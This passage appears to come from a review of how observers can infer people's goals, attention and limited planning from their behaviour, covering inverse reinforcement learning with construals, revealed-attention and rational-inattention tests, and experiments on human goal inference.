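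The researchers simulated 100 drives on one road and gave the IRL observer the true reward function. The observer could then add a bonus for driving on any ice and another for driving on ice between two cones. It could also adjust β, the chance of a completely random action, and the discount factor. The researchers tried three versions of IRL, each with more freedom than the last.

Even the best imitation differed clearly from the original driver. It was more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed the two icy patches between the cones about equally often, but the imitation crossed one and largely avoided the other. This is probably because the imitation, though attracted to ice, still accounts for how slippery it is and what it might slide into. A driver who hasn't noticed the ice has no reason to treat the two patches differently.

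Attention-aware inverse planning fitted the drives best, but it had an advantage because the same model generated them. Banerjee and colleagues also picked this road to show that IRL can fail, so the result doesn't indicate how often it fails. IRL might have done better with a more flexible reward function. With a separate reward for every action in every square, it could match how often the driver took each action, but those rewards would be little use for predicting the driver's actions on another road.

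### Real traffic and simulated drivers

Banerjee and colleagues next used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. They replayed the scenes in a simulator, where a simulated driver controlled one vehicle and the rest followed their recorded paths. They chose scenes in which the driver had to respond to other vehicles, for example by giving way, changing lanes or joining a highway.

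Planning separately for every construal would have taken too much computation. The researchers therefore used a single neural network already trained to drive, and removed vehicles from its input to simulate a driver who had left them out of the construal. In one highway scene, the network drove almost normally when the only vehicle in its input was the one it had to pass. When the only vehicle in its input was one behind it, it drove straight towards its goal and crashed.

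The simulated drivers had three biases, based on how another vehicle was moving or where it was:

- whether it was in the direction the driver was heading;
- whether it was travelling in the same direction as the driver;
- whether it was getting closer to the driver or further away.

The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights for these biases. Each driver completed 80 drives of nine seconds, or about 12 minutes of driving, and the method reliably recovered the weights from these drives. In a separate test with between 1.5 and 75 minutes of driving, the estimates stopped improving much after about 12 minutes. An observer would probably need to watch an ordinary driver for longer, because most driving contains fewer moments when missing a vehicle would change what the driver does.

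Banerjee and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by allowing only construals that contained exactly one other vehicle. A scene with 15 vehicles has 15 of these, but 32,768 possible construals in all, and each additional vehicle doubles that number. Evaluating the 166 single-vehicle construals in the ten scenes took an hour. At that speed, evaluating every construal for one 15-vehicle scene would take more than eight days, though running more of the simulations in parallel would shorten this.

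This restriction also removes the trade-off between detail and effort. Every construal contains one vehicle, so all construals take the same effort, and effort doesn't affect which one the driver chooses. The test therefore shows that an observer can infer which vehicle a driver tends to watch when the driver watches only one, but not that the observer can infer how many vehicles the driver considers. That number would reveal how much effort the driver puts into planning.

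### From simulated drivers to people

In these driving tests, the observer knew the driver's reward function and had a complete list of the possible biases. It also knew that drivers kept the same construal from start to finish, whereas a real driver can notice something halfway. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one icy patch and then avoids a second. A driver without this bias who noticed the ice only after slipping on the first patch could take the same route. To tell these drivers apart, an observer could watch them on the same road the next day. The driver with the bias would probably cross the first patch again, while the other might remember to avoid it.

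In Chen and colleagues' just-in-time model, people add details to a construal as they plan. If they do, an observer who assumes one fixed construal will sometimes mistake the order in which the planner noticed things for a lasting bias. The observer could use the just-in-time model instead, but would then have to consider many possible sequences of noticing and forgetting.

People seem to have attentional biases of the general kind that Banerjee and colleagues simulate. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, for example, people tended to concentrate on one side of a maze. But the researchers found this tendency in awareness ratings, and an observer who had only people's routes would have had much less evidence of it.

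Banerjee and colleagues say that testing their method on human behaviour is an important next step. The closest existing work with real drivers is *Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (2026), which studied how 18 people in a driving simulator divided their attention between the road and another task. Its method used their speed, glances and pupil size to infer when each driver was distracted and how much they valued the other task compared with safety. It detected distraction better than a common rule based on two-second glances. Some drivers were very cautious, while others gave the other task a high value even when they were highly distracted.

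This method infers both attentional state and preference from a person's behaviour, which Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tried. However, it estimates how distracted a driver is rather than which objects are missing from the driver's plan, and it needs eye measurements as well as actions. Eye measurements might also help infer construals, though a driver can look straight at a patch of ice and still plan as if the road were dry.

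## Was a passed-over option unknown, unattended or unwanted?

An observer may work out that the near café was missing from the walker's plan without learning whether she didn't know about it or didn't think of it. Rane and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. They describe the same agents both as not realising they could use the notches and as not paying attention to them. The difference matters to a friend who wants to help. If the walker doesn't know about the café, the friend should tell her where it is. If she knows but forgets, she needs a reminder at the right corner. If she doesn't like the place, she needs neither.

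The three explanations are:

- Ignorance: the café is not in her knowledge, and she has no reason to suspect that it exists.
- Inattention: she knows about the café, or could find it if she looked, but leaves it out of this decision.
- Indifference: she considers the café and doesn't value it enough to go there. This includes disliking it.

### Why one walk is weak evidence

Let a be the chance that the walker considers the café, and g the chance that she goes in if she does. Then

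P(she passes by) = 1 − a × g

Suppose a walker who likes the café goes in 95% of the time when she considers it, and one who doesn't like it goes in 5% of the time. Suppose also that an inattentive walker considers it on one walk in ten. The chance of passing by is then:

- 1 under ignorance, because a is 0;
- 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905 under inattention;
- 1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.95 under indifference.

When she walks past the café, the observer learns that a × g is probably small, but not whether a or g is small. An observer who starts with 40% on ignorance, 40% on inattention and 20% on indifference moves to 42%, 38% and 20% after one such walk, and to about 50%, 30% and 19% after five. Even the five-walk shift depends on the inattentive walker having a fresh chance to remember the café each day. If she has forgotten it until something reminds her, five walks are no more informative than one.

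### Changing the walk

The observer can learn more by changing something that affects *a* differently in each case. The next table gives the chance that the walker goes in, *a* × *g*, in four situations. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Ignorance | Inattention | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 0% | 9.5% | 5% |
| The value of everything doubles | 0% | 57% | 5% |
| Someone told her about the café last week | 76% | 19% | 5% |
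| The café is in plain view | 90% | 90% | 5% |

Doubling the stakes gives the inattentive walker more reason to think, so her chance of considering the café rises to 60%. It has no effect on the ignorant walker, who doesn't know the café exists. If both are told about the café, then a week later the ignorant walker considers it 80% of the time, because not knowing was her only obstacle. The inattentive walker already knew about it, and considers it only 20% of the time. Putting the café in plain view removes both obstacles and raises the chance to 95% for each walker.

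The table below shows the observer's beliefs. Each of the last six rows starts from the beliefs after one ordinary walk, so the three changes are alternatives.

| What the observer sees | Ignorance | Inattention | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| She passes by on an ordinary walk | 42% | 38% | 20% |
| Stakes double, and she goes in | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Stakes double, and she passes by | 54% | 21% | 25% |
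| She has been told, and goes in | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| She has been told, and passes by | 17% | 51% | 32% |
| Café in plain view, and she goes in | 52% | 47% | 1% |
| Café in plain view, and she passes by | 15% | 14% | 71% |

If the walker goes in when the stakes double, she was almost certainly inattentive before. If she passes by, the observer learns much less, because an inattentive walker would still pass by 43% of the time. Putting the option in plain view is the best test for indifference, but it can't distinguish ignorance from inattention.

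The observer can also combine the tests. If the person passes by when the stakes double but goes in after someone tells her about the option, the probability that she hadn't known about it is 89%. The observer should raise the stakes first, because once the person knows, nobody can make her ignorant again.

The table assumes that the first two walkers would like the café. A walker can also be unaware of a café she wouldn't like, and she will keep passing it after she learns about it. Or she may consider the café but wrongly believe it is closed, which looks like indifference until someone corrects her.

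### Why raised stakes need a cue

The walker has to decide whether to look before she knows what she will find. Her decision can therefore depend only on what she expects, and she should look if

s × p × d > c

where p is the chance she gives to there being a better café, d is how much better she expects it to be, s is the factor by which the stakes have risen, and c is the cost of looking. In the earlier example, p × d was 1 and c was 1.5, so she looked only when everything doubled in value.

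Now suppose only the near café improves, because it hires an excellent barista, and nothing on the main road advertises this. The observer can see that the walker has more to gain, but the walker can't. Her p and d are unchanged, so she walks past as before. An observer who expected an inattentive walker to respond to the improvement would wrongly take this as evidence against inattention.

A sign about the barista would give her a cue, but it could also change her preference. A walker who used to prefer the other café might now go in because the coffee really is better. Doubling the value of everything avoids this problem because it leaves her preference between the cafés unchanged. She also notices the doubling without looking down any side street. For example, coffee might matter more to her than usual because she has a long day ahead.

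If p is 0, no increase in the stakes is large enough. This is true of an ignorant walker, but it can also be true of someone surrounded by clues. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, model a person with a mistaken theory who ignores whatever that theory treats as unimportant. A walker convinced that the side streets contain only houses has no reason to read the signs at their corners, so she may never discover her mistake. A test that raises the stakes would suggest she is ignorant, although she passes the signs every day.

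### What happens when an option disappears

Economists have developed tests for attention that use only people's choices. They call the options that a person compares before choosing her consideration set. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that when an option outside this set disappears, the set stays the same. If S is everything available and Γ(S) is the consideration set, then

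Γ(S without x) = Γ(S), whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Suppose someone chooses x, but chooses something else when y is no longer available. If she had ignored y, removing it would not have changed her choice. She must therefore have considered y, and because she still chose x, she prefers x to y.

One of their examples, slightly relabelled here, is a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The supermarket sells four products, A, B, C and D, but each aisle holds only two, and A and B are too bulky to share an aisle. B and C always go in the first aisle when they are in stock. The shopper likes D best, then A, then C, then B.

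| In stock | In the first aisle | What she buys |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B, C | C |
| A, C, D | A, C | A |
| A, D | A, D | D |
| A, B | B | B |

An observer sees the stock and the purchases but doesn't know about the aisles. When B sells out, the shopper switches from C to A, so she must have considered B and preferred C. When C sells out as well, she switches from A to D, so she must have considered C and preferred A. She therefore prefers A to B. Yet when only A and B are in stock, she buys B, so the observer can conclude that she overlooked A. An observer who assumed full attention would conclude instead that she prefers B.

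The test is cautious and never places D in the ranking, although D is her favourite. It also reveals nothing about someone whose choices all fit one ranking, because they may be choosing the best of all the options or noticing only the ones they choose. A walker who goes to the further café whenever it is open could be such a person. If the observer can assume that she always considers at least two options, her choices between pairs reveal her whole ranking. But the observer can't assume this when trying to find out whether she considers the second café.

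The assumption about disappearing options can also fail. Closing a café that the walker ignores might make another easier to see, or she might learn something about the street from the closure. She could then change her choice even though she never considered the café that closed.

The test also doesn't separate ignorance from inattention, because Masatlioglu and colleagues' assumption fits both. Someone who doesn't know about a café won't notice when it closes. If someone has deliberately chosen which cafés to consider and one she left out closes, she has no reason to add another, because she could have added that one before. The shopper who overlooked A might not know that the shop sells it, or might not think the second aisle is worth the walk.

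### Does attention go where it is worth most?

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) tests whether a person's attention responds to what she can gain from it. An observer running this test needs to know how often she takes each action in each state of the world, such as how often she goes to a café when its coffee is fresh and when it isn't.

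Suppose only one of two cafés, north or south, has fresh coffee each morning, and each is equally likely to have it. The walker can find out which by looking carefully. Fresh coffee is worth 10 to her at the north café and 20 at the south one on weekdays, and 10 at either at weekends. Stale coffee is worth nothing. The observer finds that she picks the café with fresh coffee two-thirds of the time on weekdays and three-quarters at weekends, whichever café has it.

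| | Weekday reward | Weekend reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention as observed | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Weekday and weekend attention swapped | 11.25 | 6.67 | 17.92 |

If she swapped her weekday and weekend levels of attention, she would gain about 0.42 in total. The swap wouldn't change her total cost of attention, whatever the cost of each level, so her behaviour isn't the best response to any fixed cost of attention. It violates a condition that Caplin and Dean call "no improving attention cycles", or NIAC.

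Their other condition, "no improving action switches" (NIAS), requires her to choose the best option given the information she has. She violates it if, on the weekend days when she goes to the north café, its coffee is fresh 40% of the time and the south café's is fresh 60% of the time, because she would do better to go to the south café on those days. Caplin and Dean prove that choices fit the theory of costly attention if and only if they meet both conditions.

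Choices that pass also put limits on how large a gain is needed to justify more attention. Suppose the walker had been more careful on weekdays, picking the correct café three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds at weekends. The extra care was worthwhile on weekdays, when it gained her 1.25, but not at weekends, when it would have gained her 0.83. The gain she needs to justify the extra care must therefore be between 0.83 and 1.25.

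Caplin and Dean also tested the theory on New York University students, who saw 100 balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They had no time limit. In one experiment, 46 people had to work out whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red. They learned more when the reward for a correct answer was higher.

In another experiment, people could take $23 for certain or choose an action that paid $21 in one state and $25 in the other. With so little difference between the payoffs, it was hardly worth counting balls to find out which state it was. The researchers then added an action that paid $30 in the first state but only $10 in the second, which made counting worthwhile. Someone who counted and found it was the second state would take the $25. Adding the new action changed how often people chose the existing ones, as the theory predicts. Similarly,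 a new café could bring customers to an old one by giving people a reason to explore the street. Under standard random-choice models, adding an option could not make another more popular if everyone already considered every option.

The method needs many repeated choices, and a given level of attention must take the same effort in every situation. In its basic form, the observer also knows the payoffs and the initial probability of each state. Caplin and Dean show that the method can work without this knowledge, though the conclusions are weaker. Suppose a third café always has fresh coffee, and all fresh coffee is equally good. The walker still finds out which of the other two has fresh coffee and goes there. When the third café closes, she always goes to the north café without checking. The first behaviour implies that checking takes her no effort, but the second makes sense only if checking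 takes some effort or she doesn't care whether coffee is fresh. A preference for fresh coffee, however strong, can't explain both.

An observer can't tell from a passed test whether the person could have learned more. Caplin and Dean allow the cost of attention to be infinite, so their theory also covers people who face fixed limits. Someone who can't find out which coffee is fresh can pass, and so can someone who finds checking too much trouble.

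### What prices reveal about attention

People often stay with the same product year after year, perhaps because they like it best or because they haven't looked at anything else. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, separate these explanations by comparing how people respond to different price changes.

In standard models where everyone considers every option, responses to price are symmetric. A small rise in A's price increases B's share of customers by as much as the same rise in B's price increases A's share. This symmetry can fail if a price change also affects which options people consider.

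Suppose 1,000 people have a usual café. Of these, 400 compare it with a rival, and half of those choose the rival. The other 600 go to their usual café without thinking. A 10-cent price rise at either café makes 1% of the people who compare them switch to the other. A rise at the usual café also annoys ten more people enough to make them compare the two.

| Price rise | People who compare | People who choose the rival |
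|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 |
| 10 cents at the usual café | 410 | 209 |
| 10 cents at the rival | 400 | 196 |

The rival gains nine customers from the first price rise, while the usual café gains only four from the second. The difference of five, divided by the rival's 200 customers, is 2.5%. This is also the increase in the number of people comparing, from 400 to 410. For a small change in the usual café's price p₀, the general formula is

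change in log μ = (1 / s_rival) × (∂s_rival/∂p₀ − ∂s_usual/∂p_rival)

where μ is the share of people who compare and each s is a café's share of customers.

The same reasoning explains why a price cut at the rival may not attract inattentive customers. They haven't looked at the rival's prices, so the cut gives them no cue that anything has changed, whereas a price rise at their usual café does.

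The formula gives the change in the number of people who compare options, but not the initial number. To find the initial number, the observer has to assume either that everyone would look elsewhere if the usual café became expensive enough, or that price and attention have a particular mathematical relationship. The method also requires that people care equally about a dollar whichever option they spend it on, that hidden influences on attention are unrelated to hidden influences on taste, and that there is some limit on which options' prices can affect attention to the others.

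Symmetric responses don't prove that people considered every option. If 600 people ignored the rival whatever the prices were, their responses would still be symmetric. An observer also can't tell from an asymmetry why people didn't consider an option. They may not have known about it, may not have wanted to search, or may have been unable to choose it for a reason the observer can't see.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl checked the method with 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from random subsets of ten products. More expensive products were more likely to appear. An observer who assumed that the students had seen all ten each time would have estimated their dislike of high prices at less than a third of its true strength, because expensive products sold well by appearing more often. From the same choices, the method recovered the effect of price on both attention and taste fairly accurately,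 though its estimates were less precise for products that rarely appeared.

In this test, however, products outside the consideration set were missing from the screen. The experiment shows that the method can be used to detect absent options, but not that it can be used to distinguish a product someone overlooked in front of them from one they never knew about.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the method to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people, in which more than 90% of returning customers keep their plan. They considered a policy that would move people to a cheaper plan unless they opted out. If everyone had considered all the plans and stayed because switching was too much trouble, people would opt out and the policy would achieve little. After allowing for inattention, they estimated that moving everybody would bring negligible benefits on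 average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits. Even people who never noticed the alternative still need some effort to change plans.

### Recovering taste and attention cost together

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) turns Caplin and Dean's conditions into a method of inverse reinforcement learning. The observer watches an agent in several environments with different rewards, and looks for reward functions and attention costs that satisfy

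R(m, m) − z_m ≥ R(m, l) − z_l, for every pair of environments m and l

Here R(m, l) is the reward the agent would expect in environment m if it attended as it does in environment l, and z is the penalty for that attention. The inequality means that the agent couldn't do better by attending as it does in another environment. A second set of inequalities requires it to act sensibly on what it has learned.

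The observer needs at least two environments, because any cost of attention fits the behaviour in a single environment. The test gives a set of possible rewards and costs that explain the behaviour equally well. If the observer already knows either the rewards or the costs, the inequalities narrow down the other. Krishnamurthy warns that when both are unknown, the test loses much of its power. As in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, any behaviour is consistent with an agent that values every outcome equally, provided that its attention has no cost.

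Krishnamurthy excludes this solution by requiring the inequalities to hold by a margin. Many combinations of taste and attention cost can remain, so the observer may need other evidence to choose between them. The method also extends to agents that gather evidence gradually before acting. The observer can estimate such an agent's cost of continuing to gather evidence, even without seeing how long it took to decide.

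*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) applies this approach to groups of YouTube users. It tests whether a group's comments fit the theory of costly attention, then estimates what the group values and its cost of acquiring information. Because it treats each group as a single agent, we can't tell from the estimated cost whether a particular user ignored a video or never came across it.

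All these methods give the agent less information than an observer might assume, so a walker may not know something that the observer does. The models of choice over time that Rawat and Rust review usually give people reasons that the observer can't see instead, such as having a friend who works at the further café.

The reason an option was passed over matters when the observer wants to predict the effect of something new. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under a high tax on new cars, then used those estimates to predict what would happen under lower tax rates that Denmark had hardly ever tried. An observer who similarly explained the walker's route entirely by her taste would predict that a new sign for the near café would make no difference. But if she didn't know about the café or didn't think of it, the sign could change where she goes.

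### Gaze, hesitation and second thoughts

An observer who can see where the walker looks needs fewer assumptions. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that if eye tracking or browsing records show that someone considered an option but chose another, the observer can infer directly that she preferred the one she chose. The observer doesn't need to see her choice change when the rejected option is removed.

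However, people can look at something without considering it, like the driver who looks at ice but plans as if the road were dry. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend treating eye movements as something that makes consideration more likely, rather than as a direct measure of it. If the walker doesn't look at the café, she may not know it's there or may not be paying attention, but she may also know it well and have decided long ago that she doesn't like it.

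Hesitation is also informative. If a walker stops at a corner, looks down the side street and then walks on, she probably considered going that way, though a long pause can also mean that she is lost. If she walks straight past, the observer learns little, because she may not have known about the street, may not have thought of it, or may have quickly decided against it.

The observer can also show her what she passed over and ask whether she would choose differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used this approach to study rules of rational choice. People said which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes were correlated with response times.

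If the walker says she would have gone to the near café, that is evidence that she wasn't indifferent to it. But she could say this whether she didn't know about the café or knew about it and didn't think of it, so the observer should also ask whether she already knew about it. Her answers may not be reliable. She might say she would have gone only because the question implies that she made a mistake, or she might regret her choice only because the coffee at the café she chose turned out to be bad.

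Her later walks could provide better evidence. With the probabilities in the earlier table, a walker who didn't know about the café until someone told her would visit it on about four of her next five walks. An inattentive walker would visit on about one, and an indifferent walker probably on none. The difference between the first two may not last, because after one good coffee the inattentive walker may start to remember the café each time she reaches the corner.

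## Do people allow for limited thought when they judge others' goals?

A friend who sees the walker pass the near café may reach a sensible conclusion without calculating a likelihood for each explanation. People often judge each other's goals from behaviour that makes little sense as a perfect plan. Researchers also use these judgements as a standard for algorithms, so it matters how people make them. In Rane and colleagues' mazes, most people worked out what an inattentive agent wanted, but the instructions had told them agents could miss the notches.

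### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) designed an observer that allows for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. One of their examples is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who treats every error as random might predict the smoker's behaviour well but misjudge what they value.

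Evans and colleagues model abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting. A reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1, a person who chooses between $100 and $110 a day later values them as follows:

| When the $100 is available | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 55 | $100 |
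| In 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |

On the 30th day, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. An MDP's discount factor γ never causes such a reversal, because each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same γ.

People may or may not foresee the reversal. A naive agent plans as if its future self will rank the options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The other branch was closer to where she started, so her route was poor whichever food she preferred. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop Alice entered.

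Suppose a doughnut is worth 10, the café meal is worth 32, and the discount depends on the number of steps, with k = 1. These numbers are invented. From the start, the options look like this:

| Option | Steps until the reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café, short route | 6 | 4.6 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 3.6 |
| Nearer doughnut shop | 2 | 3.3 |
| Doughnut shop on the short route | 3 | 2.5 |

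Alice is naive and sets off on the short route. When she reaches the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth the full 10 to her, while the meal is three steps away and worth only 8, so she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would go in too, so for her the short route leads to a doughnut worth 2.5, and the long route is her best option.

An observer who knows everything except the value of the meal can now estimate it. Alice's walk implies a value between about 23 and 40. If it were lower, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were higher, she would have resisted temptation. Beth's walk implies a value between 30 and 40.

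In the full model, the observer jointly infers the agent's preferences, beliefs, discount rate, amount of random error, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. The observer can therefore consider explanations other than temptation. For example, if the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have gone there first because she thought it was open.

### Do people explain the walks in the same way?

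Evans and colleagues showed each of 120 people one of the two walks. Everyone had already seen the agent go to the café twice and knew that its beliefs were accurate. They then rated four explanations supplied by the researchers, who had taken them from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

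In a second experiment, 71 people wrote explanations without knowing the agent's preferences or whether its beliefs were accurate. Some mentioned temptation unprompted. Others suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop or liked the further one better. For both walks, the model and the people agreed on which three of four types of explanation were most likely. This is a lenient test, since two random rankings would have the same top three a quarter of the time.

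The third experiment asked 50 people directly about an agent's preferences. After seeing it go to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, 54% concluded that it preferred the café. The model gave this a probability of 59%, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Many people therefore didn't just count visits. However, 54% is only 27 of the 50 people, which is close to an even split. It also doesn't measure how confident each person was, so it isn't directly comparable to the model's 59%.

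None of these agents limits its planning to save effort. The experiments show that people consider temptation and ignorance, but not necessarily that they consider the effort of thinking.

### Recognising a goal from a failed plan

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether people allow for limited search. They extended Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' limited-search model with accidental actions, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and temporary confusion about the goal, such as spelling "pear" as "paer".

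In the gem puzzles, 18 people watched 16 routes and repeatedly judged which gem or gems the agent most likely wanted. In one route, the agent used its key too early and got stuck on the way to the red gem. People recognised that it wanted this gem as soon as it opened the first door, and the limited-search model made the same inference. A Boltzmann observer's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

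Across all 16 routes, the limited-search model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87. In a second task, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The correlation there was 0.86. In both tasks, the full model correlated better with people's inferences overall than either the Boltzmann model or versions that left out one kind of mistake.

The results for particular mistakes were more mixed. In the gem puzzles, models that allowed only for accidental actions did slightly better than the full model when the agent's mistake was an accidental action. In the word task, the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this was because the agent had to undo only one or two actions, which could look like random slips. The advantage of modelling limited search was clearest when poor planning had lasting consequences.

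The researchers chose each model's settings to best match people's judgements, so the high correlations are partly due to fitting. However, the full model also did well with most of the other settings they tried. Its agent draws a search budget at random, regardless of the gem's value or how hard it is to think ahead. The experiments therefore support the idea that people expect others to plan imperfectly, but they don't show that people expect others to weigh a goal's value against the effort of planning.

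### Quick choices and strong preferences

Observers can also learn from how long someone takes to choose. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who immediately chooses a film over a hike, but hesitates before choosing a film over a museum. She probably likes museums more than hiking, though her choices alone don't show this.

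Their observer assumes that the friend decides according to a drift diffusion model. In this model, she gathers noisy evidence about two options, a and b, until the total in favour of one reaches a threshold θ:

dx = β(u_a − u_b) dt + σ dW

Here x is the evidence so far, u_a and u_b are the values of the options, β is her sensitivity to the difference between them, and the last term is random noise. Without the noise, the decision would take θ / (β × the difference in value). If the film is worth 3 more to her than the hike but only 1 more than the museum, she would take three times as long to choose between the film and the museum as between the film and the hike. The observer uses Bayes' rule to work backward from the decision time to the difference in value.

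In the first experiment, 415 participants watched someone take between three and nine seconds to choose an item from one of two bowls. They rated the person's preference on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong). Each extra second lowered the rating by about 2.9 points, although roughly one in ten participants ignored the time.

In the second experiment, 478 participants predicted a choice they hadn't seen. After watching someone choose A over B quickly and A over C slowly, participants on average put the chance that the person would choose C over B at 58%. When the person had instead chosen B over A quickly and C over A slowly, they put the chance of choosing B over C at 65%. The model predicted equally confident answers in the two cases, so it matched the direction of participants' inferences better than their strength.

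A quick choice should reveal less about a careless person, who might decide quickly even without a strong preference. Gates and colleagues tested this in three further experiments with about 480 people each. People inferred stronger preferences from faster choices and from more careful choosers, but only one experiment gave significant evidence that decision time mattered more when the chooser was careful. In that experiment, which used text messages, only a quarter of people consistently recognised the distracted chooser as careless. It is therefore unclear whether people combine time and carefulness as the model does.

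Observers may be able to infer someone's preferences without seeing what they choose. According to Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others*, people in another experiment learned someone's social preferences from only the options and the decision times. Their predictions were best when they also saw the decisions.

Observers can make accurate inferences of this kind even when the chooser thinks inefficiently. Gates and colleagues cite research in which people spent too long choosing between similar options, where little was at stake, and earned more after researchers cut off their slow decisions. An observer could still infer from the slowness that the options were close in value.

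### Thinking, daydreaming or remembering

A long pause can also mean that someone's mind has wandered. In *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning*, Berke and Jara-Ettinger (2021) asked people to infer why an agent paused while solving a maze. Their model assumes that people expect others to think efficiently, a principle they call rational mental effort.

Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation* (2023), tested this principle with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which a player slides cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded grid. The model assumes that a player works backwards from the red car to whatever is blocking it, and tends to consider the easiest-looking moves first. It estimates the effort of a move as

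1 + effort of clearing everything in its way + 1 if it blocks a later move

Suppose three cars block the red one. Two can move freely, and the third can move once a fourth car is out of its way. Clearing them takes an estimated 1, 1 and 2 units of effort, so freeing the red car takes 5. The simulated player usually estimates only about one move ahead, so it can misjudge a difficult move and have to start again.

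The model then converts the number of moves considered into time, at an average of 1.8 seconds per move. If a puzzle normally requires considering five moves, the player should need about nine seconds. A 30-second pause would suggest daydreaming, and a one-second pause would suggest that the player remembered the solution.

In each of two experiments, 120 people watched videos of puzzles that a character named Alex was solving. In one experiment, they judged how much of each pause Alex had spent daydreaming, and in the other, how much of the solution Alex had remembered. The table shows how closely three models matched the average judgements.

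| Model | Daydreaming | Remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Considers easier-looking moves first | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Searches all moves in a fixed order | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Counts the moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The first model matched people's judgements significantly better than the second in both experiments, so people seem to expect Alex to choose sensibly what to think about. The researchers fixed both models' settings in advance, which makes this stronger evidence than if they had adjusted the settings to fit the judgements.

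However, people were told that Alex sometimes daydreamed or remembered, and practice videos showed them how long Alex normally took. They also knew what Alex wanted, so they didn't have to infer a goal. The experiments don't show whether people expect Alex to think longer when a solution is worth more, because every video ended with Alex solving the puzzle.

In *Hard choices*, Liu, Cushman and colleagues (2019) come closer to testing whether people weigh mental effort against its benefits. They asked four- and five-year-olds to help a character named Bob choose between two rooms. One room had a single path and the other had several, but every path led straight out, so the rooms differed only in how much deciding they required. Children usually chose the simpler room for Bob. This preference was much weaker when they had to predict what Bob would choose for himself with a map.

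In another version, Bob wanted to practise solving mazes, and children no longer favoured the easier maze. They seem to understand that effort can be worthwhile when someone wants to learn. But choosing an easy room for Bob is different from expecting him to avoid thinking, and the prediction task gave only weak evidence that children expect this.

### Matching judgements and explaining them

A model can match people's judgements without describing how they make them. Gates and colleagues found that a model in which the options race to a threshold fitted their first two experiments as well as the drift diffusion model did, and they don't claim that people use the drift diffusion model. Averages can also hide individual differences. In Alanqary and colleagues' experiments, people selected one or more goals, and the researchers averaged these selections into graded probabilities, so a group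 could look moderately confident even if each person in it was certain.

Some explanations of how people infer goals are implausible because they would require too much mental work. In a workshop version of their paper, Alanqary and colleagues note that eight blocks have about 400,000 possible arrangements, and a standard Boltzmann observer would need to calculate the value of each one. People watching the blocks almost certainly don't do this. They might use a shortcut, such as noticing that the letters on the stacked blocks nearly spell "pear".

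People who judge others' goals may also have reason to limit their own thinking. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) models an observer who gives up points to watch others and takes this loss into account. Such an observer could stop watching once one explanation seemed likely enough, even if more evidence would have changed the answer.

Some evidence about how people judge the Rush Hour pauses comes from Berke, Sterling and colleagues' *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking* (2024), in which 294 of 300 people said they had tried to solve at least some of the puzzles themselves. If they had assumed that Alex thought at their own speed, faster solvers would have inferred more daydreaming, but the correlation between solving time and judged daydreaming was only 0.02, or 0.04 after adjusting for puzzle difficulty.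 People may therefore use their own attempt to estimate how hard a puzzle is, then adjust for how quickly Alex thinks. A preprint, *People Reconstruct Others' Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, reaches the same conclusion from six experiments.

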